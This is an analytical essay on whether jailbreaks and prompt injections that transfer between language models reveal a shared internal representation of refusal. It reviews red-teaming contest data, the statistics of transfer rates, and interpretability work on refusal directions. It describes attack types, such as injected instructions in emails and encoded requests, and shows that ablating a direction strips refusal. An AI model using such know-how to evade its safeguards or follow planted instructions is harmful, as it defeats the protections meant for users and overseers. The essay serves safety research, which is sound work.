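# What the transfer of adversarial prompts between language models shows about how they represent refusal

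## Refusal, adversarial prompts and the argument from transfer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. Users keep getting round these refusals with adversarial prompts, which are inputs written or computed to make a model act against its training or instructions. Some adversarial prompts found on one model (the source model) also work on another (the target model), even when a different company built it. This is called transfer, and it raises the question of whether the two models have learned the same internal representation of refusal.

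### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a vast amount of unlabelled text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The training procedure adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this stage as learning general patterns that later training can specialise. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe.

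Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the usual process, in which developers fine-tune the model on example dialogues and use preference optimisation to push it towards answers that people or other models rate higher. Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches refusal, uses the same methods, but developers combine them differently. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families. Developers had trained Qwen and Yi to refuse through fine-tuning, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 through preference optimisation.

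Both methods work on the model's outputs and don't specify how the network should represent a harmful request internally, or how that representation should lead to a refusal. Two models could therefore refuse the same requests through quite different internal processes.

### Activations and directions

The network is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list using its current values and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. These lists are the model's activations. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

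One can also treat such a list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is then a recipe for moving the point: raise some of the numbers and lower others, in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions of this kind. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

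$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, $v_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ (say, "this text is in French"), and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present. So if two inputs differ in only one concept, subtracting one activation from the other leaves roughly a multiple of that concept's direction. In practice, researchers subtract averages, such as the mean activation on English texts from the mean on French ones. Arditi and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models, and found a "refusal direction" that controls whether the model refuses.

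Networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions then cannot all stand at right angles to one another, an arrangement that goes by the name of superposition, and the price is interference. With directions of length one, reading concept $j$ off the activation gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

which is the true value plus a contribution from every other active concept whose direction leans towards or away from $v_j$. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at a time, so the error stays small. An attacker can look for an input that activates many slightly leaning concepts together, until their sum swamps the true value. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this could be the main reason why attacks on image networks work at all, though they also note that no explanation has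 yet won wide acceptance.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse. A prompt injection makes a model break its instructions, and is often placed in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. NIST traces prompt injection to application developers combining their trusted instructions with untrusted text in a single input. Suppose an assistant summarises a web page on which somebody has planted an instruction to forward the user's mail. The assistant should decline to forward it because the instruction came from the wrong party. But forwarding mail is an ordinary task, so safety training against harmful requests may never have covered this case.

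People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as the blogger Simon Willison (2024) complained, and the two overlap, since an attacker can use a prompt injection to deliver a jailbreak. But they provide different evidence about refusal. A jailbreak that transfers has defeated a refusal in both models, while a prompt injection may transfer only because both models follow instructions wherever they find them.

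### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers knew about transfer between image classifiers by 2014. They had found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and that the altered pictures, called adversarial examples, could also fool networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on different pictures. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant part of which two models share, but it also constructed cases without any transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the best-known explanation of transfer. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and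 $y = -1$, a feature is useful for predicting the label if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker's small changes to the image can destroy that correlation. Classifiers learn useful features whether or not they are robust. Because the non-robust features are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and a change that flips one of these features will mislead all the networks that learned it.

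Andy Zou and colleagues demonstrated transfer between language models in 2023. They computed adversarial prompts on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that these prompts succeeded more than 45% of the time. Transfer is a practical worry because an attacker can prepare a prompt on a model whose weights anyone may download, then try it on a closed commercial one. However, Angell and colleagues call transfer between language models inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training.

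### Four premises

The step from transfer to a shared representation of refusal, and from there to a warning about defences, rests on four premises:

1. Adversarial prompts transfer between models more often than the general strength of the prompts explains.
2. They succeed by changing the target model's representation of refusal.
3. The best explanation is that the source and target models share that representation.
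4. Using different models therefore protects little against adversarial prompts.

Adversarial prompts could transfer between two models for three reasons that do not require the models to have separately developed a shared representation of refusal. The models may have the same gaps in what they refuse even though their internal computations differ. They may have learned from common training data, which would account for any similarity between them. Or the prompts may be strong enough to work on most models, for reasons unrelated to the particular pair.

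Strong prompts alone can produce a good deal of apparent transfer. If half the prompts in a collection succeed on any model 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a prompt picked at random succeeds on the target model in 50% of attempts. Among prompts that have just succeeded on the source model, four-fifths are strong ones, so the success rate on the target rises to 68%, although nothing links the two models beyond the quality of the prompts. Transfer supports Premise 1 only if the success rate is higher than that.

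*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives some support to the idea that jailbreaks transfer because models share training. A jailbreak that works reliably on one model transfers more often to models built from the same pretrained base than to models built from another, and a different training data recipe lowers the transfer rate by a further 0.022. But models from the same base probably also have similar activations, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the transfer comes from shared training data or similar representations.

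Premise 2 is a claim about mechanism, so counting successful attacks cannot establish it. NIST distinguishes attacks that exploit a conflict between following instructions and safety training from attacks written in a form that the safety training didn't cover but the model can still process. In the second kind, the model may not represent the request as harmful, so its representation of refusal could be intact but not activated.

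The argument depends mostly on premise 3, for which the work on images offers both a precedent and some warnings. Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so the labels look mistaken to a person. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly when the wrong class was random and 43.7% when it followed a fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after training on the original pictures. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. The experimenters then trained five network designs on a fixed-rule set made with a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs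 that had learned most from this set, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks use common features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can work without any of this. The paper's adversarial examples fooled the network they were aimed at 98.6% of the time, but fooled a freshly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. With the standard method, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed their theory explained all adversarial examples, and that the result strengthened the link between transfer and common features, because networks could not learn the true classes from the examples that failed to transfer. That seems right, and it also means that a successful attack on one model is evidence of shared features only if it transfers to another.

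Stevinson and colleagues went further and controlled the representations themselves. They proved that, in a simple linear network, if the feature directions of two models differ only by a rotation, the same changes to the input are optimal against both. Two models can therefore share a representation even if their numbers differ, as long as the angles between their feature directions match. They then trained small networks from different random starting points on three kinds of artificial data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs determined part of the arrangement and raised transfer to 33%. When correlations ran across all the inputs, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

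This experiment shows directly that shared geometry can produce transfer. However, the networks were tiny, and their shared geometry came from the data, so common data was the cause of the shared representation here rather than a competing explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between image networks with different learning objectives. Language models mostly start with the same objective, predicting the next token, which should favour transfer between them, but they share that objective before any training in refusal.

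That gap matters for premise 3. The features in the image studies served the network's main task, whereas refusal is added late to a model that can already process text. Angell and colleagues say that the mechanism of jailbreaks is unknown. They suppose that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, and infer that models which represent inputs similarly will have similar flaws. Their reasoning would hold even if the models shared only a general representation of text and each refused in its own way.

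Premise 4 matters because developers rely on several safeguards at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how they combine measures in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the harm if any one fails. A diversity-based defence, such as having one company's model check the answers of another's, relies on different models failing on different attacks. Suppose each model misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both; if the two models miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Premise 4 implies that the true figure is near one in ten, but a shared representation of refusal would not be enough to make it that high. Checking an answer is a different task from deciding whether to give one, and a prompt that stops one model from refusing does not necessarily stop the other from recognising a harmful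 answer.

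## How transfer is measured and how much has been found

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial prompts from a source model that also succeed on a target model. Premise 1 depends on how far that rate exceeds what strong prompts and a weak target would produce by themselves.

### Transfer rates and base rates

Researchers do not agree on which prompts to count. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, count every prompt that an attack method produced for the source model, including those that failed there. They also report a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. Of the 13 attack methods they tested, three had an average ratio above 1. The highest was 2.62, for a method that succeeded on the targets only 11.4% of the time. They suspect that the ratio exceeds 1 when the source model has had better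 safety training than the target, so a prompt can fail on the source and still succeed on the target. A high ratio may therefore reflect a difference in robustness between the two models more than anything they have in common.

Other studies start only from prompts that succeeded on the source. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $a$ on model A and $b$ on model B, and that chance affects the two answers independently. Averaging over attacks, a randomly chosen one breaks A with probability $E[a]$ and breaks both models with probability $E[ab]$. Therefore

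$$P(\text{B falls} \mid \text{A falls}) = \frac{E[ab]}{E[a]} = E[b] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{E[a]}$$

The first term, $E[b]$, is the base rate at which attacks from this collection break B, whether or not they break A. The second term is positive if attacks that do well on A also tend to do well on B.

Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks succeed with probability 0.8 on either model, and the other 80 with probability 0.05. The base rate on B is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. The product $ab$ of an attack's success probabilities on the two models averages 0.13, so the covariance is $0.13 - 0.20^2 = 0.09$, and the transfer rate is $0.20 + 0.09/0.20 = 0.65$. An attack that has broken A is more than three times as likely to break B as a random attack, although the models have nothing in common except that the same attacks are strong against both.

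The excess vanishes if one looks at the two groups separately. Strong attacks that broke A go on to break B 80% of the time, as strong attacks do anyway, and for weak attacks the figure is 5%. More generally, let $s$ be an attack's general strength, meaning its average success over many models. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(a,b \mid s)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[a \mid s],\, E[b \mid s])$$

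The first part is the tendency of the same attacks to succeed on both A and B when the attacks are equally strong. Premise 1 is about this part. The second part exists because some attacks are stronger than others.

Now suppose A and B do share a weakness. Twenty attacks succeed with probability 0.8 on A and B but 0.05 on a third model, C. Another twenty succeed with probability 0.8 on C but 0.05 on A and B, and the remaining sixty succeed with probability 0.05 on all three. The transfer rate from A to B is 0.65, as before, but the rate from A to C is about 0.09, less than half of C's base rate of 0.20. Data on A and B alone could not distinguish this case from the earlier one, so a test of premise 1 needs several models.

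A test for a weakness shared by two models also needs to control for the general strength of each attack, the robustness of the target and the attacker's task, since some tasks are easier to get any model to do. The estimate of attack strength should come from models outside the pair. Otherwise it will count the shared weakness as attack strength.

However, controlling for strength can hide transfer caused by a shared representation of refusal. If every language model represented refusal the same way, an attack on that representation would work on all of them. It would look like a strong attack, so the control would remove its transfer. A controlled test can still detect whether pairs of models with similar representations share more attacks than equally robust pairs with dissimilar ones. Angell and colleagues looked for this difference among 20 models.

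### Two public competitions

Much of the data on transfer between commercial models comes from Gray Swan, a company that pays members of the public to attack AI systems in contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models acted as agents (systems that can use tools as well as answer) in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical clerk. Over 60,000 attempts made a model break the rules of its deployment.

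The organisers then tried attacks designed for each model on the others. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers, puts the share that transferred at between 15% and 50%. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred best, and the less robust models were vulnerable to attacks designed for almost any other model. Models from the same developer, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also had similar weaknesses.

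*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* treats the high transfer rates as a sign of shared vulnerabilities, and also suggests using transferability as a proxy for the strength of an attack. These two interpretations are hard to reconcile, because if transfer mostly reflects an attack's strength, a high transfer rate is weak evidence that any two models have anything particular in common.

The similarity among one developer's models is the more interesting result, because general strength does not obviously explain it. But the comparison did not control for robustness, and models from the same developer may be about equally robust. They also tend to share data and training methods, which could explain the pattern even if models from different companies do not resemble each other.

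Gray Swan held a second contest in the last quarter of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) includes a more detailed transfer matrix from it. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code files and other material that an agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

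To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They reran the resulting 2,679 attacks on the 13 models and two others, but used only 2,449 of them on the four models that could not process images. Overall, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

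The averages conceal a large difference between sources:

| Model on which the attacks were found | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

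The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries against other models, but the attacks that succeeded against Qwen failed against Opus. At least 95 of the 276 Qwen attacks failed against every closed model.

### Why attacks transfer from robust models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, is a little more cautious. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes shared weaknesses in following instructions as a potential explanation for why the most widely successful attacks worked.

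They could be right about those weaknesses, but the asymmetry is poor evidence for them. The probability that an attack breaks both A and B does not depend on which model one lists first. It follows that

$$\frac{P(\text{B falls} \mid \text{A falls})}{P(\text{A falls} \mid \text{B falls})} = \frac{P(\text{B falls})}{P(\text{A falls})}$$

When the same attacks are tried on two models and some succeed on both, attacks transfer more often from the more robust model to the weaker one than the other way, by exactly the ratio of the models' attack success rates. This is true whatever the reason some attacks work on both. If Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had faced the same attempts, and 0.5% had succeeded against Opus and 8.5% against Gemini, attacks would have transferred 17 times as often from Opus to Gemini as from Gemini to Opus. In the contest, participants chose which model to attack, so the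 models faced different attempts and the transfer rates need not match this ratio.

Base rates determine only the ratio between the transfer rates in the two directions, so they don't explain why so many of the attacks that broke Opus worked on other models. Differences in the attacks' strength can explain this too. An attack that broke the most robust model is probably strong and will break most of the others, while an attack that broke a weak model may not be strong. Suppose that five attacks in 100 succeed 30% of the time on a robust model and 80% on a weak one, while the other 95 succeed 0.1% and 40% of the time. Attacks that broke the robust model then break the weak one 78% of the time, and attacks that broke the weak model break the robust one 3% of the time. This closely resembles the contest's matrix, even though the two models in the example have no particular features in common.

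The same numbers are also consistent with shared features. An attack's "strength" only summarises how often it works, and some attacks may be strong because they exploit something that all the models learned. If the same attacks succeeded on both models in some pairs more often than the models' robustness implied, the matrix would be evidence that those particular models share features.

Only one result might show that attacks transfer better within a model family. Attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed on Opus more than 10% of the time, and Anthropic made both models. However, Sonnet was among the most robust models in the contest, with an attack success rate of 1.0%, so attacks that broke it should be strong. Attacks found on Claude Haiku 4.5, a third Anthropic model with a rate of 1.3%, did not exceed 10% on Opus. The strength of the Sonnet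 attacks seems to explain their success on Opus at least as well as the shared family does.

A single scale of robustness describes jailbreaks less well. Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attack methods against ten models. Qwen2.5-Max, from Alibaba, was less robust on average than OpenAI's o1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the methods succeeded 35.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-Max, 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% on o1-mini. Yet a method that disguises the harmful request as a different task never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, while it succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time on two other Qwen models, so here too, knowing a model's developer doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will work.

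In another reversal, a method that encodes the request worked 42.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 9.5% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much weaker overall. Perhaps a model must be able to decode the text before it can answer the request. If so, the difference would come from the models' abilities and would reveal little about how they represent refusal.

These success rates do not measure the transfer of fixed prompts, because several of the attack methods adapt their prompts to the target. They show that models differ in ways a single strength score does not capture. Premise 1 requires some of those differences to match across separately trained models, and a matrix of raw success rates is not enough to establish that.

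### What the transfer rates count

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their transfer figures from the late-2025 contest may be inflated, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. An attack listed under Opus may have started out on an easier model. If so, its success on weaker models partly reflects how the participant developed it.

The organisers removed exact duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the set can still contain many near-copies of one idea. One participant wrote the largest group of near-copies, 63 prompts that had worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity.

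Near-copies matter because the covariance formula averages over attacks. If the 20 strong attacks in the earlier example of 100 are variants of a single template, counting that template once leaves 81 attacks and lowers the transfer rate from 0.65 to 0.175. Both rates are correct. The first is relevant to an operator who expects attackers to reuse the template, but someone trying to infer what two models have in common has much less evidence than 100 attacks would suggest. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, raises a related worry about training. A larger collection of attacks may mostly repeat one attack, and agents trained on more of them became easier to hijack.

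The averages also depend on which models the attacks were found on. Most were found on weak models, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 on Nova 1 Premier, compared with 44 on Opus. The 2.5% success rate on Opus amounts to about 67 successes. Based on the published rerun and transfer rates, at least 40 of these came from attacks found on Opus itself or on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though such attacks made up only 7% of the set.

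The high transfer from Opus may also partly reflect the scenarios its attacks came from. In the contest's two main waves, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Even if they also broke it in all four pilot scenarios, its 44 attacks cover only 17 of the 41. If every model was easier to break in those scenarios, part of the high transfer is due to the scenarios rather than the attacks. A fair comparison would use attacks from Opus and from other models within the same scenarios.

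Luck plays a part as well. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the very model they had broken. With A in place of B, the formula gives the expected rerun rate:

$$P(\text{A falls again} \mid \text{A fell}) = E[a] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{E[a]}$$

In the two-group example, the rerun rate is 0.65, the same as the transfer rate, so an attack is as likely to work on B as on a second try on A. The rerun rate is therefore a better yardstick for transfer than 100%. For the Claude and GPT models it was at least 50%, about the same as for several weak models, so a transfer rate of 50% may be close to the most one could expect between equally robust models.

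Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model, and they recommend repeated runs in future. A single run cannot distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that always works or never works. Single runs also leave a wide margin of error when the sample is small. With 44 attacks and a true success rate of 50%, the 95% margin is about 15 percentage points either way, and it would be wider if some attacks were near-copies of others.

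Repeated runs matter for jailbreaks too, because the attack method used to generate a prompt is a poor guide to how well that prompt works. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts per question with each method and measured how much success varied. The method with the highest average success across the ten models, 66.6%, was also the least stable. Its average standard deviation was 0.44, and the maximum for a series of successes and failures is 0.5. Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of each prompt separately, over repeated answers.

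### Judges and definitions of success

A person or, more often, a program must decide whether an attack succeeded. In the late-2025 contest, 32 of the 41 scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues set the pass mark at 7 out of 10 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data.

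Robustness is harder to interpret when an attack counts as successful only if the model takes the harmful action and its reply mentions neither the action nor the injected instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the condition on the reply. Opus 4.5 took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, and only 24% of those cases met it. Counting harmful actions alone shrinks the gap between the models from 17-fold to about eightfold. Part of Opus's apparent resistance to attack is a greater tendency to mention the injected instruction or the action afterwards, which is good in an agent but has little to do with refusal.

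Judging errors can also make a prompt appear to transfer when it does not. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels and found that a panel of several models misestimated the attack success rate by only 0.34 percentage points, while a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66. The judges' errors often came from surface cues, such as an agreeable opening phrase, or from harmful content placed inside fiction. A prompt that asks for fiction will tend to elicit it from every model, so if it misleads the judge on the source model, it will probably mislead the judge on the target too and appear to transfer. Checking a sample of successes by hand would catch this if the sample included successes on both models.

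### Prompt injections and refusals

Both contests are imperfect tests of refusal. The late-2025 contest consisted entirely of prompt injections, and the organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. An attack like this, or a planted instruction to forward the user's mail, can succeed without overcoming a refusal.

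There is some evidence that models have a separate mechanism for following injected instructions. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) derived a direction by comparing a model's activations when it followed an injected instruction with those when it resisted. Subtracting this direction from the activations on retrieved text reduced attack success rates in five open models from 21–100% to 0–17%. Russinovich fitted the direction separately for each model, so this does not show that the models share it. But it does suggest a possible explanation for transfer between injections that does not involve the refusal direction.

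The spring 2025 contest included a more varied mix of attacks. Some participants used direct conversation to try to obtain prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, which is close to an ordinary jailbreak. These attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect injections of all kinds. A transfer matrix that combines the two averages over at least two kinds of failure. A matrix for the direct attempts alone would be a better test of premise 1 for refusal.

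The organisers of the late-2025 contest asked vendors to switch off any separate filters around their models, so the results concern the models themselves. In this respect the contest suits the question well, because two companies' filters might block the same prompts for reasons unrelated to how their models represent refusal.

### Later rounds

The models in both matrices date from 2025 or earlier, and Gray Swan has kept testing newer ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

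Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 19 contests and 147 tested models by early December 2026. In the November round of 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This 38-fold range is wider than the 17-fold range in the late-2025 contest, although the tasks and participants differed.

Jailbreak tests also give widely varying results across models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

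Success rates and costs for individual models show that base rates differ so widely that we should expect strongly asymmetric transfer among the models of 2026 as well, whether or not they represent refusal in the same way. These figures do not show which prompts work on which pairs of models.

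## What a model's representation of refusal is

Premises 2 and 3 assume that a model has a representation of refusal that a prompt can change and another model can share. Most researchers who look for one start from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models. Adding or removing that direction strongly affects refusal, but so does adding or removing other directions. It is also unclear whether the direction represents the harm in a request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

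### The refusal direction

To find a model's refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_{l,i} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h_{l,i}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h_{l,i}(x)$$

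Here $h_{l,i}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ for the request $x$, and $D_{\text{harm}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ are the sets of harmful and safe requests. The formula gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. The chosen direction was the candidate that best controlled refusal on 32 further requests of each kind while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

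Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

which sets the component along $\hat r$ to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. On a second set of 159 requests, Qwen 7B's attack success rate rose from 7% to 79%. Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to 23% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in place, and reached 80% without it. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the models were still able to answer ordinary questions.

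Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues added it to the activations at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they selected it for having these effects and describe the result as an existence proof. They also acknowledge that its meaning is unclear, and that it could represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. The yoga answer fits the first two, since the model gave a danger as its reason, but the model may only have been completing a refusal in the usual way.

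All 13 models have such a direction, but each direction belongs to its own model's activation space. The finding therefore does not show that the models share a direction, or that one model's direction would work in another.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without subtracting averages. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

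They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take several directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, and consider every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

in which at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. These combinations form a cone. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them by ablation. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The samples became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

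A five-dimensional cone need not contain five separate mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other when later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

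Several directions came close to passing this test and still controlled refusal, though each additional one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction. Refusal may therefore depend on several components, in which case damaging any of them could weaken it.

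The number of mechanisms is uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, generated using the difference-of-means direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also searched for any direction that can control refusal, and some of those they found may play little part when the model processes an ordinary request.

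Because of the cones, studying transfer requires comparing more than one direction per model. Two models could each have several refusal directions and share only some of them.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when they lack the necessary information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals to help with crimes, to write hate speech, to give professional advice, and to answer questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

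Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, but two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 just because both subtract the same average over benign requests, as nearly all of these directions do. Suppose that the average activations for two kinds of refused request and for benign requests are all equally far apart. The three points then form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions are the sides that start from the benign corner, so they meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. So we would expect the measured cosines even if the two kinds of refused request were no closer to each other than to benign requests.

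The interventions are better evidence that the different kinds of refusal have something in common. Joad and colleagues steered three models on 200 requests, half of which the models had already refused without steering. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or benign. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen 7B's refusal rate at about 50%. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, and others made it cite danger or illegality.

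Ablation showed a clearer difference between the directions. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from only one kind eliminated less than 25% in 27 of 33 cases. Arditi and colleagues also drew their harmful requests from several collections, so perhaps their single direction worked well partly because it averaged over several kinds of refusal.

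Joad and colleagues explain these results using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures of partly the same features.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a component shared by both kinds of refusal in a better-controlled experiment, described in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a real person's phone number. The other two are nearly identical to these, but the model can properly answer them. Each kind of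 refusal therefore has its own comparison, which rules out the triangle effect. The two refusal directions still had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, in six models from three families.

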